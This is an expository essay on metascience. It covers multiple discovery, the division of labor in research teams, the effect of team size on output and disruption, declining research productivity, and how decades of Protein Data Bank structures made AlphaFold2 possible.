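If 1,000 possible discoveries have an average of one discoverer each, about 37% of them are never made. Of the 632 that are made, 264, or about 42%, have two or more discoverers. The share is higher among discoverers than among discoveries. Only 368 of the 1,000 discoverers are alone in making theirs, so if any one of the other 63% had been absent, someone else would still have made the discovery.

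Simonton used the model to argue that a long list of multiples doesn't make discovery inevitable. Discovery would be inevitable only if the average, *m*, were high. If *m* were 5, researchers would miss fewer than 1% of possible discoveries, and 97% of those they made would have several discoverers. Cases with five discoverers would also be about twice as common as cases with two, but on Merton's list, cases with two are 30 times as common as cases with five.

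The close match in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because Price could choose any number of possible discoveries. His choice of 1,000 gives the right totals, so only the proportions test the model. The list also has eight discoveries with six or more discoverers, while the model predicts about one such discovery. This may be because famous multiples are easier to find, or because some discoveries are much easier to make than others. If half of the possible discoveries had an average of 0.2 discoverers and half had 1.8, the overall average would still be 1, but 49% would go unmade and 55% of those made would be multiples. Nobody has observed the missed discoveries, and any estimate of their number depends heavily on assumptions like this one.

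### The same discovery, or only a similar one?

Some historians doubt that the entries on these lists are really the same discovery. Thomas Kuhn argued this in 1959 about the conservation of energy, which a dozen scientists supposedly discovered between about 1830 and 1850. He found that most had only part of the idea, and that the parts differed. Inventions raise the same problem. Kevin Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a list of 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, but a bulb that soon burns out is much less useful than one that can light a house.

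A stricter definition of multiple discovery removes cases from the lists and lowers the model's average number of discoverers per possible discovery. If that average is 0.5, 61% of possible discoveries go unmade, and only 23% of those made have more than one discoverer. If most multiples are only loose resemblances, individual discoverers are much harder to replace than Ogburn and Thomas believed.

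The reply is that a replacement only has to be close enough to the original for other researchers to use it in the same way. INSEAD Knowledge describes a way of finding "paper twins", reports of the same discovery by different teams, from how scientists share credit. Some twins are more alike than others, but the examples include discoveries that won the Nobel Prize in 1975, 1993 and 2019. In the 1975 case, Howard Temin and David Baltimore had separately found an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and either report would have been enough for other biologists to start using it. The reply works best when there is a definite thing to find, as there was here. It is weaker for a theory, because the first version often determines which questions people ask next. Inventions are harder to judge because patents usually go to one winner, whereas scientists can share credit.

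### A delay or a permanent loss

In the chance model, a discovery missed in one period can still be made in a later one. Most of Ogburn and Thomas's multiples fell within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, so the period used here is ten years. If researchers keep looking and each possible discovery continues to be made an average of once per decade, 37% of possible discoveries remain unmade after ten years, 14% after twenty and 5% after thirty. Somebody who makes a discovery that everyone else has missed brings it forward by ten years on average.

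Ten years is probably too short. Once a discovery is well known, nobody can make it independently, so a list of multiples will contain very few pairs forty years apart, even if many replacements would have taken that long. Researchers may also stop looking for a discovery. In the subfields that lost a star, newcomers brought different ideas, and perhaps nobody pursued some of the questions the star would have asked next. A discovery missed this way can remain unmade indefinitely, and it would not appear in any list of multiples.

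A delay can do great harm even when the discovery is certain to come. If a treatment saves 10,000 lives a year and arrives five years late, 50,000 people die who would have lived. Delays also add up when each discovery depends on the one before. A scientist who repeatedly makes discoveries a few years early can move a whole field forward, even if others would eventually have made each one.

When several capable groups are working on a well-known problem, who makes the discovery mostly affects when the answer comes, probably by years rather than generations. The discoverer matters more when few others would have asked the question, and in deciding which way a subfield goes. The evidence is not enough to tell how many important discoveries are of each kind. My best guess from the lists is that most discoveries people noticed at the time were of the first kind, but the lists are biased toward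 those that were noticed.

Having an idea early doesn't always speed up progress. If Goodenough had published his theory thirty years later, it would still have preceded the experiments that made it useful, and physicists in the 1990s might have lost very little.

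## How do research teams divide the thinking and the technical work?

John Goodenough's theory had to wait for experimenters in other laboratories. In most projects now, one team develops the ideas, runs the experiments, and publishes under a single list of names. A reader can't tell from the list who thought of the question and who spent months running an instrument. Metascientists have tried to find out by searching the files in which scientists write their papers and by counting the tasks that authors report doing.

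### Personal shortcuts in LaTeX files

Many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists write in LaTeX, a typesetting system in which authors mix commands with their text. They can define their own commands, called macros, as shortcuts for symbols they use often. Most people reuse their macros across papers, so a macro is a rough clue to who wrote the text.

Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, used these signatures to estimate who wrote what. They listed the macros in each author's earlier papers, using 1.6 million source files from 1991 to 2023. When one of those macros appeared in a later paper, they credited the coauthor who had used it before, or divided the credit if several had. In a 2012 paper by Huber and Lindner, they matched 40 macros to Lindner and 8 to Huber, and so estimated that Lindner had written five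 sixths of it. They produced estimates for 730,914 papers with more than one author.

They then looked at where each author's macros appeared in the 411,808 papers with recognizable sections. In most laboratory sciences, the first author does the largest share of the work and the last author leads the group. First authors' macros clustered in technical sections such as the methods and results, while last authors' macros clustered in the introduction and discussion. In a smaller set of 61,931 papers, people who worked on the introduction also tended to work on the discussion and conclusion, while those who worked on the methods tended to work on the results. The study's own team divided the work similarly, with Wu, the last author, leading the conception and the writing, and Yang and Pei analyzing the data.

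These figures compare each author's sections with that author's own total, so they don't show who wrote most of a section. Suppose a first author leaves 40 macros in a paper, 10 of them in the introduction, and the last author leaves 8, 4 of them in the introduction. The last author put half of her writing into the introduction and the first author only a quarter, but the first author still wrote more of it. In the study, first authors did contribute the most writing overall. The results therefore show what senior authors concentrate on, but not whether they do most of the conceptual writing.

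Yang and colleagues tested the method against nearly 1,300 contribution statements from four journals. Of the people the method identified as writers, 88% were also listed as writers in the statements, and the method found 69% of the writers the statements named. But the test covered only who had written something, so it can't confirm the result about sections. A comparison with editing logs from Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor, covered only two papers, and its moderate correlation of 0.50 could be due to chance. More reassuringly, the estimated contributions fell steeply from first author to last in computer science but stayed nearly level in economics, where coauthors usually list their names alphabetically.

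The method is biased against students, who have few earlier papers and so few macros on record. It also credits authors with any macro from their earlier papers, even if a coauthor typed it, so a PI who signs many students' papers gets credit for their macros. This probably makes the difference between the two groups look smaller. Most importantly, the method measures only writing, so it misses somebody who ran an instrument for a year and wrote nothing. LaTeX is also uncommon in biology and medicine, where much laboratory work takes place.

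### What authors report doing

Several biomedical journals fill some of this gap by requiring authors to declare who did what. *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production* (2016), by Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues, analyzed these declarations in 87,002 papers from PLOS, a publisher whose journals mainly cover biology and medicine. PLOS asked authors about five standard tasks. The table gives the share of all author listings that included each task, and the average number of years since those authors' first papers.

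| Task | Share of author listings | Mean years since first paper |
|---|---|---|
| Conceived and designed the experiments | 45.6% | 13.2 |
| Contributed reagents, materials or analysis tools | 34.8% | 12.7 |
| Wrote the paper | 45.5% | 12.6 |
| Analyzed the data | 50.6% | 10.5 |
| Performed the experiments | 49.3% | 6.8 |

Authors who did only one task most often performed experiments. Those who wrote the paper had usually also designed the study and analyzed the data. Experimenters who did a second task mostly analyzed data. Running experiments was the most common task for authors up to about seven years into their careers and the least common after about fourteen, but many scientists kept analyzing data throughout their careers.

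Although the LaTeX study found that first authors write more of the technical sections than their PIs do, first authors also do plenty of the thinking, so teams don't split cleanly into young technical workers and older thinkers. In every discipline, first authors had done more than 82% of the five tasks on average, while last authors had done 60–68%. Middle authors in biomedical research had done 42%. On a typical paper, then, the person running most of the experiments also helps to design them, and those with purely technical tasks are in the middle of the author list.

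The split is also sharper in some fields than others. In biomedical research and clinical medicine, at most 10% of authors had done all five tasks and 27–29% had done only one. In mathematics and physics, about a quarter had done all five. Larivière and colleagues think mathematicians share the work more evenly because it is mostly theoretical, but suspect that the physics figures partly reflect a custom of crediting everyone.

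People who only run experiments rarely work alone. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Co-contributorship Network and Division of Labor in Individual Scientific Collaborations*, examined 138,787 PLOS papers and identified authors who did all their tasks without a coauthor's help. These authors supplied materials or tools more often than chance would predict, and performed experiments much less often. In the largest teams, about 95% of authors shared every task they did with a coauthor. Experimental work seems easy to separate from writing and design, but hard to divide into tasks that one person can finish alone.

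All these studies depend on what teams choose to declare. A powerful member can negotiate a mention under "conceived", while technical staff who aren't authors don't appear. The declarations also count people rather than hours, so an entry looks the same whether the design took an afternoon or a year. This makes them only rough evidence about how much research time goes to technical work.

### How the division changes as teams grow

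Scientists can specialize more in large teams than in small ones. Haeussler and Sauermann (2016), in *The Division of Labor in Teams*, measured this in 12,995 papers from the journal *PLOS ONE*, with 83,727 author listings. In teams of two, the average member did about 80% of the activities listed on the paper. In teams of 14 or more, the average was about 43%.

The share of specialists levels off at around 30% once a team has about 15 members, and the share of generalists settles at around 18% in teams of ten or more. Even large teams keep some people who work on nearly everything, perhaps because someone has to combine everyone's work.

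Writing becomes concentrated much faster than laboratory work. The numbers of people in this table come from multiplying the shares by the team size.

| | Team of 2 | Team of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of authors who wrote | 90% | 32% |
| Number who wrote | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Share who performed experiments | 63% | 51% |
| Number who performed experiments | 1.3 | 10.2 |

A team ten times larger thus has about eight times as many experimenters but only three and a half times as many writers. The number of people who conceive and design the study grows at a rate similar to the number of writers. Haeussler and Sauermann offer two explanations. Perhaps a study needs about the same amount of conceptual work whatever its size, in which case a PI can direct a larger team with little extra effort. Or perhaps conceptual work grows with the project but is hard to split among people, in which case the PI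 may hold up the rest of the team. Contribution statements can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't record how long anybody spent on the design or how long others waited for it.

*Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams* (2020), a Phys.org summary of the published study, gives the same figures for specialists and generalists as the working paper. But the working paper, which counted the field labels on each article, found less division of labor in interdisciplinary projects, while the published version found more. The published version added that a team combining an engineer with a biologist divides its work quite differently from a team of bioengineers. The effect of team size appears solid, but the effect of mixing disciplines depends on the definition of interdisciplinary work.

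### Flat and hierarchical teams

In one team of ten, two people might make all the decisions while eight carry them out, and in another, most members might do both. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, investigated whether this difference affects the research. They took 89,575 reports of authors' activities from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*, and grouped the 25 most common activities by which ones the same people tended to do. The three groups were leading activities, such as conceiving, designing, supervising, interpreting and writing; direct support, such as collecting, preparing, performing and analyzing; and indirect support, such as commenting, discussing and providing materials.

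They then defined the lead ratio, or L ratio:

L = number of authors with a leading role / total number of authors

A team with two decision-makers out of ten has an L ratio of 0.2, and a completely flat team has a ratio of 1. The average in the reports was about 0.4.

Most papers have no contribution statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to guess who led each one, using signs such as each person's career length and the number and influence of their earlier papers. They applied it to 16.4 million papers published between 1950 and 2015. For papers that had statements, the guessed ratio correlated at 0.66 with the reported one, so it accounted for a little under half of the variation.

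Papers from flat teams were more likely to be among the 10% with the most unusual combinations of topics. Papers from hierarchical teams more often extended existing ideas. They received more citations than papers from flat teams within ten years, but fewer after twenty. Leaders published more in hierarchical teams, and supporting members published more in flat ones. The differences remained in comparisons of papers by the same scientist that adjusted for team size, funding and members' career ages.

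Despite the word "drive" in their title, Xu and colleagues say the causes remain unclear. Comparing a scientist with herself removes fixed differences between people, but not differences between projects. A PI who already knows what to do can hand out the tasks, and the result will probably extend earlier work. When nobody knows what will work, more of the team has to help decide, so the novelty of the project would produce the flat team and not the other way around. The guessed ratios also rely on seniority, so a "flat" team in these data is partly a team with many experienced members.

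The share of papers with an L ratio below 0.5 rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. The simplest reading is that a growing share of scientists carry out plans someone else has made. But laboratories may also have become more willing to list helpers as authors, which would lower the ratio even if nobody's work had changed. *Not Just Large* (2026) applies the same ratio to East Asia and reports that hierarchical teams dominate research there. A second measure of hierarchy gave similar results.

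### Which members best predict a paper's impact

If the leaders supplied nearly all the value of a paper, one would expect the record of its strongest author to predict how well it does. Ahmadpoor and Jones tested this in *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (2019), with 24 million papers and 3.9 million US patents. They estimated an index of individual citation impact, *a*, for each person by following that person across different collaborations. They then estimated how the indices of a team's *n* members combine:

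team impact = *b* × [(*a*₁^ρ + … + *a*ₙ^ρ) / *n*]^(1/ρ)

Here *b* is the advantage of working in a team of that size, and ρ determines whose record counts most. If ρ is large and positive, the strongest member decides the outcome. If ρ = 1, the members' records are averaged in the ordinary way, and if ρ is very negative, the weakest member decides. In a typical field, the best fit was close to ρ = −1, the harmonic mean that also appears in Amdahl's law.

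If two coauthors have indices of 10 and 2, their ordinary average is 6, but their harmonic mean is only 3.3. Doubling the stronger author's index to 20 raises the harmonic mean to just 3.6. Increasing the weaker author's index from 2 to 3 instead raises it to 4.6.

The result counts against Jonathan and Stephen Cole's suggestion, made about physics, that a paper's lesser-known authors are interchangeable helpers. But it is evidence about the value of better colleagues, while a laboratory deciding whether to hire another technician needs to know the value of having more of them. The result could also arise because an eminent scientist gives less attention to a paper with a weaker partner, or saves her best ideas for stronger ones. A low index also does not show that someone did the technical work, since a young theorist could have one, and technicians who never become authors have no index.

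### Is technical work routine?

So far, "technical" work has meant little more than work on experiments or methods, which isn't necessarily routine. A task can require a lot of judgment even if a laboratory assigns it to its most junior member.

Haeussler and Sauermann's data weakly suggest that it matters who does the experiments. Among teams of the same size, papers gained more citations when a larger share of the team's more highly cited members took part in the experiments. The share of less cited members taking part made no clear difference. Accomplished scientists may be better at recognizing interesting and unexpected results, or they may join in when a project already looks promising. Haeussler and Sauermann call both explanations speculation. The pattern also disappeared when they ranked members by number of papers instead of citations.

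For *In the Backrooms of Science* (1994), the sociologists Stephen Barley and Beth Bechky observed technicians in biology laboratories. They found that technicians turn physical materials, such as living cells, into data, such as a number or a graph, which scientists then interpret. Much of the technicians' skill went into preventing and fixing problems. Some problems came from mistakes or broken equipment, but others had no cause that anyone could identify at first. To deal with them, technicians relied on knowing how their own cells and machines normally behaved, which they had learned mostly from practice and from one another.

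This work fits the definition of routine labor well except when something goes wrong, because nobody can settle in advance how to fix a fault that nobody has identified. A few laboratories are too small a sample to estimate how often this happens, but the many protocol changes in the cancer replications suggest that it is common.

### Lasers that nobody could build from a paper

The sociologist Harry Collins found a case of know-how that people can't write down. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser, after other scientists had published details of it. None of them built a working laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in touch with someone who had already built one, through visits, telephone calls or a transfer of staff. Advice from people who had only read about the laser wasn't enough.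 A detail such as the length of a connecting wire could decide whether the laser worked, and even successful builders didn't always know which details mattered.

Collins used the term **tacit knowledge** for this kind of skill, which people can use but can't fully put into words. It is hard to classify as either routine labor or insight. Copying a laser has a fixed goal, needs no new idea, and can be checked by switching the laser on. Yet competent physicists who had the published design failed, because it left out part of the method.

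A lack of tacit knowledge can therefore slow research even when a team has enough ideas and workers. One visit to a laboratory with a working laser may help more than ten extra physicists who have only the paper. The problem tends to ease with time. Laboratories can now buy a TEA laser from a manufacturer instead of spending months of skilled work building one. Collins studied the laser when it was new, so established techniques probably require less unwritten skill than his case suggests.

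### An odd mark on a chart

In the summer of 1967, Jocelyn Bell (now Bell Burnell), a graduate student at Cambridge, began a survey with a radio telescope she had helped to build. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed it to find quasars, very bright and distant objects, by the twinkling of their radio signals, so the goal and the method were already settled. The telescope's pens covered nearly 100 feet of chart paper a day, and Bell's job was to go through it by eye, mark the twinkling sources and reject interference from human activity.

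After six to eight weeks she noticed a patch of what she called "scruff" that didn't look quite like either. It took up about a quarter of an inch on a 400-foot chart, and she remembered seeing it before in records of the same part of the sky. She and Hewish decided to record the source again with the paper running faster, which would spread the signal out and show its structure. For some weeks the signal was too weak. At the end of November the fast recording worked and showed regular pulses about one and a third seconds apart.

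Hewish first thought the pulses must be artificial, because no known star changed so quickly. But the source returned about four minutes earlier each day, as the stars do, and a second telescope detected it too. Just before Christmas, Bell found another pulsing source in a different part of the sky. These were the first known pulsars, and their discovery during a survey of quasars opened a new branch of astronomy. Astronomers soon identified pulsars as spinning neutron stars, the collapsed remains of larger stars.

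Checking the charts was routine labor by almost any definition, but weeks of it had taught Bell what ordinary records looked like, so she noticed a mark that didn't fit. Someone who saw only her finished list of quasars could not have discovered pulsars, because the list left out such marks. Bell and Hewish also needed research judgment to decide that the mark deserved telescope time and to work out which recording would explain it. If a technician had checked the charts under instructions to report quasars and discard everything else, the team might never have investigated the anomaly.

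Famous cases like this one are a biased sample. Histories leave out the odd marks that turned out to be a passing car, so it is hard to know how often close attention to routine records is worth the time. Cambridge already had computers that might have taken over some of the work. Bell Burnell recalled in a 1977 talk, *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*, that the group decided against using one at first because they wanted to get to know the telescope's behavior and thought a person could recognize different kinds of signal that would be difficult to program a computer to find.

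## Does adding research workers produce more progress?

Antony Hewish had one graduate student reading nearly 100 feet of telescope chart a day. A second reader would have sped up the work, but it's hard to say whether the group would have found more pulsars or only more quasars. Author lists and timesheets don't show whether extra workers lead to more important discoveries, so metascientists compare groups with many workers to groups with few. The answer depends a good deal on whether they count papers or try to measure the papers' importance.

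### Why professors at elite universities publish more

Professors at the most prestigious American universities publish about twice as many papers as those at the least prestigious. In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) argue that this is mainly because these professors have more people working for them, rather than because they are better scientists.

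The study covers 78,802 faculty at 262 universities between 2008 and 2017, and draws on 1.6 million publications and a federal survey of graduate students and postdocs. Zhang and colleagues ranked departments by how successfully they placed graduates in faculty jobs elsewhere, and divided them into ten levels of prestige. They classed a professor's paper as a group paper if it had a coauthor who shared the professor's address but wasn't on the faculty, and so probably belonged to the professor's research group. All other papers counted as individual, even those coauthored with professors elsewhere.

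In 12 of the 25 fields, professors usually lead a group and publish with its members. In the other 13 they usually don't.

| Papers per professor per year | Fields with research groups | Fields without |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1.92 | 1.05 |
| Individual papers | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Group papers (the difference) | 1.18 | 0.27 |

The whole gap in publications between fields with and without research groups comes from group papers, since professors in fields with groups publish slightly fewer individual papers than the others. Fields also differ in how much work goes into a paper, so comparing more and less prestigious departments within each field gives better evidence. In the fields with research groups, the most prestigious tenth of departments had on average 4.2 times as many funded researchers per professor as the least prestigious tenth, ranging from 1.4 times in psychology to 8.2 times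 in biology. "Funded researchers" here means all postdocs, plus graduate students on research assistantships, fellowships or traineeships. Members of elite groups were hardly more productive than members of other groups, with each step up the ten levels of prestige raising a member's output by only 0.0075 papers a year.

Labor doesn't explain the whole increase, though. The number of individual papers, which the professor's own group had no part in, also rose with prestige. It rose by 0.04 a year per step, compared with 0.06 for group papers, so individual papers made up about two fifths of the increase. Zhang and colleagues call this part modest and don't explain it. Lighter teaching at rich universities might be one reason.

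### Professors who changed universities

Elite departments might attract both the best professors and the most students, so the students needn't be the cause of the professors' higher output. To check this, Zhang and colleagues followed professors in group fields who changed universities in mid-career. They compared those who joined departments with more funded labor to those who joined departments with less, matching them on field, rank, gender, earlier output, earlier group size, and the prestige and labor supply of the department they had left. They dropped 28 professors who had no good match, which left 778. Three to four years after the move, professors in the departments with more labor had 0.9 more group members than the others, give or take 0.4.

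This comparison measures the size of the group, not the number of papers. Zhang and colleagues show separately that, over a career, professors with the same number of group members published nearly the same number of group papers, whether or not their university was prestigious. But they identified members from the names on papers. A student who never published with the professor isn't counted, so a productive professor will seem to have a larger group than an unproductive one with the same staff. Counting members over three years at a time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Professors also choose where to move, and a department that expects a recruit to do very well may offer more help.

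Even so, the study makes it fairly likely that more workers lead to more papers. It is much weaker evidence about routine labor, because students and postdocs also contribute ideas and the survey leaves out technicians. It provides almost no evidence about the papers' importance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare the merit of individual papers, so a professor with twice as many students might be making twice as many discoveries or splitting the same discoveries among more papers.

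### What each extra member adds

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked principal investigators (PIs) directly about the size of their groups, which avoided the problem of counting members from papers. They had usable replies from 398 PIs in British biology departments. The average group had 7.3 people, including the PI, and had published 22 papers in five years.

They first fitted a curve of the form

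papers = *a* × (group size)^*b*

If *b* is 1, doubling the group doubles the papers. The estimate was 0.57, so doubling the group raised output by only about 48%. People usually call this diminishing returns and imagine that the tenth member gets in the way of the other nine. But when Cook and colleagues fitted the raw numbers, a straight line did just as well as a curve:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the PI)

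Each extra person added about two papers in both large and small groups. Papers per person fall as groups grow only because the principal investigator (PI) accounts for about ten papers and each group has one PI. This would also reconcile the result with Zhang and colleagues, who found that a group's papers rise in step with its number of members.

By this formula, one group of ten people publishes about 27 papers in five years, and two groups of five publish about 35. Cook and colleagues therefore favor funding more PIs with small groups, unless other members cost less than a fifth as much as a PI. They concede that recruiting more PIs would probably lower the average quality of PIs. The link between group size and output may also run partly the other way, because PIs who publish a lot find it easier to get money to hire people. The ten papers may not show what a PI could do alone, because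 the papers in the study had 9.3 authors on average, many of them presumably from other groups.

The type of worker mattered. A postdoc added about 3.5 papers in five years and a PhD student about 1.5. The number of technicians, whose work is probably closest to routine labor, had no detectable effect. I wouldn't read much into that, because the average group had only half a technician, which leaves little to measure. Comparing groups also misses the work of a technician who looks after a microscope for a whole department, because that work helps every group in it.

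Larger groups published only slightly better papers, as measured by citations. Doubling a group's size was associated with about 9% more citations per paper per year, and size explained only about 2% of the variation in citations.

Other studies of group size disagree. The review *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* found 12 studies that each gave a single result for research teams. Three reported diminishing returns, three increasing returns and three constant returns. Two found that output peaked at a medium size, and one was unclear. Increasing returns were more common in studies of whole universities and institutes, perhaps because these can share expensive equipment.

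### Do small teams make the more original discoveries?

Citation counts treat a paper that starts a new line of work the same as one that improves an old line. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, published in *Nature* in 2019, tried to separate the two in more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They used the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had introduced in 2017:

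*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

Here *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. If none of the papers that cite it also cite its references, *D* can reach 1, and the paper counts as disruptive. If all of them do, *D* can fall to −1, and the paper counts as developmental.

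Suppose six later papers cite a paper but none of its references, two cite both the paper and its references, and four cite only the references. Then *D* = (6 − 2) / 12, or about 0.33.

Wu and colleagues found in a 2017 preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, that disruption fell with each additional team member. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Teams of ten were 50% more likely than solo authors to write a highly cited paper, but these papers were seldom among the most disruptive. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, and other researchers took longer to notice their papers.

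A solo theorist and a team of fifty experimenters do different kinds of science, so Wu and colleagues also compared papers that the same person wrote in teams of different sizes. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained. That still doesn't show that adding a colleague makes a project less original, because the kind of project may determine the team's size, just as it may determine how flat it is.

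### The dispute over the index

In the example above, suppose the paper had also cited a popular methods paper. Of the six papers that cited it but none of its original references, three also cite this new source. Another 12 unrelated papers, not counted before, cite the new source but not the paper itself. Now *F* is 3, *B* is 5 and *R* is 16, so *D* drops from 0.33 to −0.08 and the paper is classed as "developmental", even though its influence hasn't changed.

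Larger teams cite more references, which could account for the whole finding that their papers are less disruptive. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) tests this on 47 million papers. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of solo authors. When they recalculated the index, disruption rose with team size. Deleting references changes which earlier papers count as well as how many, so they treat the test as a diagnostic and not as a measurement of cause.

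They then proposed a new index, which compares a paper with its references one at a time and averages the scores. Average disruption on this index rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Huang and Xie checked the index against six lists of celebrated papers, including Nobel Prize-winning work. Given a random celebrated paper and a random ordinary one, the new index ranks the celebrated paper higher 94–98% of the time, depending on the list, compared with 26–79% for the original index.

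Lin, Yang and Wu replied within weeks in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). Their example is Bose–Einstein condensation, in which very cold atoms behave as a single quantum object. One team first achieved it in 1995 in a gas of rubidium atoms. Soon afterward a second team did it in sodium and produced a condensate more than a hundred times larger, and members of both teams shared a Nobel Prize. The sodium paper was a great achievement, but it built on the rubidium paper. Its score changes from −0.55 on the original index to +0.61 on the new one.

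Nearly any famous paper will look disruptive on the new index, because most of its references are cited much less than it is. A reference can pull the score below zero only if more than half of the papers that cite the paper being scored also cite that reference. For example, if a paper has 1,000 citations and refers to one with 400, the score against that reference is (600 − 400) / 1,000, or +0.2, even if all 400 citing papers cite both. This advantage for famous papers may be a large part of why the new index is so good at finding prize-winners.

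Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equal numbers of references, and found that teams were more likely than solo authors to write papers among the 5% most developmental. This is weaker than the original claim, because large teams could write more of both the strongly developmental papers and the disruptive ones. Huang and Xie find that the original index falls steeply as reference lists get longer, up to about 30 references, but Lin and colleagues find no consistent trend among teams of the same size. Both used the OpenAlex database, and the contradiction remains unexplained.

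The effect may also be very small. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts* (2024) adjusts for the growth of citations over time and finds that disruption rises slightly with team size, by only 0.09 standard deviations between a team of 2 and a team of 25. Most papers score very close to zero, so ranking them by percentile, as Wu and colleagues did, can make tiny differences look large. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, object that counting citations for only five years hides the influence of small teams, which often takes a decade or more to appear. But Huang and Xie found that the original index fell with team size whether they counted citations for 2 years or for 30, so the length of the period is probably not the main issue.

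I'd treat the claim that small teams are more disruptive as unsettled. Even if it is true, funders should be slow to act on it, because a negative disruption score hardly makes the work on the sodium condensate a lesser kind of science.

### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

Whole fields add workers too. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

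growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The best-known example from Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the pace has stayed the same, each researcher contributes about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues report similar declines across other industries, products and firms.

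In this account, the extra researchers were necessary just to keep up the pace. By the same identity, a chip industry that had kept its 1970s workforce would now need 36 years for a doubling that used to take two. The identity can't show how much of the work was routine. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of college-educated men, so an expensive machine counts as several people.

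Some economists question whether constant percentage growth should be the benchmark, for example in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on an early version of the paper. Doubling a chip's transistors from 2,000 to 4,000 adds 2,000, while doubling them from 2 billion to 4 billion adds 2 billion. If the later step takes 18 times as many people, each of them still adds over 50,000 times as many transistors. Percentages make sense for explaining economic growth, which economists measure in percentages, but they don't show that individual researchers achieve less than they used to.

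The added researchers may also be less able than the earlier ones. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the labor force in research tripled. They infer ability from earnings. College graduates who leave research earn less than those who stay, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than average. On this view, part of the decline is temporary and will stop when the research share stops rising. But earnings are a doubtful measure of scientific ability, and a halving is much too small to explain an 18-fold change. Cole and Meyer also found no sign that a hiring boom had brought weaker people into American physics, although they studied a shorter period and checked only whether anyone had cited the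 physicists.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, disagree more directly. They tracked the patents of all US firms for 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research input had risen. Firms that patented more still grew faster, by about as much as before, but the growth that firms achieved apart from their patenting had fallen. If they are right, research workers are as productive as ever and the slowdown has other causes. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas have become harder to sell. The weak point of the 2026 paper is its use of patents as a unit, because a firm can split one invention into several patents, just as a professor can split one study into several papers.

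### Fifty years of protein structures

All these measures count a worker's output at the time, or citations in the years that follow. Some work, such as biologists' collection of protein structures, becomes much more valuable once enough of it has accumulated.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Biologists worked out the first shapes in the 1950s by X-ray crystallography, growing a crystal of the protein and reconstructing the positions of its atoms from the way it scatters X-rays. This is slow and expensive, and sometimes the crystal never grows. The archive for these shapes opened in 1971 with seven structures and held nearly 200,000 by 2022, according to *Protein Data Bank*. *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* reports that at least 60,000 structural biologists have contributed to it. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, a paper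 on the archive's European branch, estimates that reproducing the whole archive would cost about $19 billion, or very roughly $100,000 per structure.

*AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) recounts how the early structures raised the question of whether one could predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold2 largely succeeded in 2020. It predicts where a protein's atoms will be from its sequence and related sequences in other organisms. The developers trained it on the archive, which then held more than 170,000 structures according to *Structural biology*. During training, the program predicts a structure that biologists have already solved, and an algorithm adjusts the program to reduce the error. By 2024 the public database held over 214 million of its predictions, according to *AlphaFold Protein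 Structure Database in 2024*. That is about a thousand times the number of structures that laboratories had solved in half a century.

The laboratory work supplied both the correct answers that this kind of training requires and the tests. In the CASP contest, entrants predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released, so nobody can cheat or fool themselves about how well a method works. Archive staff checked each entry and kept the formats consistent, which is routine labor in the strict sense. Solving the structures often wasn't routine, and *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* notes that many of them earned Nobel Prizes. Most of these biologists wanted to understand one protein, not build a training set, and the archive made their results available to everyone else.

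AlphaFold2 also needed a method, which the archive did not supply. The first AlphaFold learned from the same archive, but in the 2018 contest it predicted only 24 of the 43 hardest targets with high accuracy, according to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*. AlphaFold2 did far better two years later, and new data probably weren't the main reason. The first AlphaFold had 29,427 structures to train on after its developers removed close relatives. *DeepFold* grouped similar proteins in the archive of February 2022 and got 31,911. The two filters differed, so the comparison is rough, but the supply of distinct examples doesn't seem to have changed much. The figures also suggest that the $19 billion overstates what AlphaFold2 needed, since many entries are near-copies of one another.

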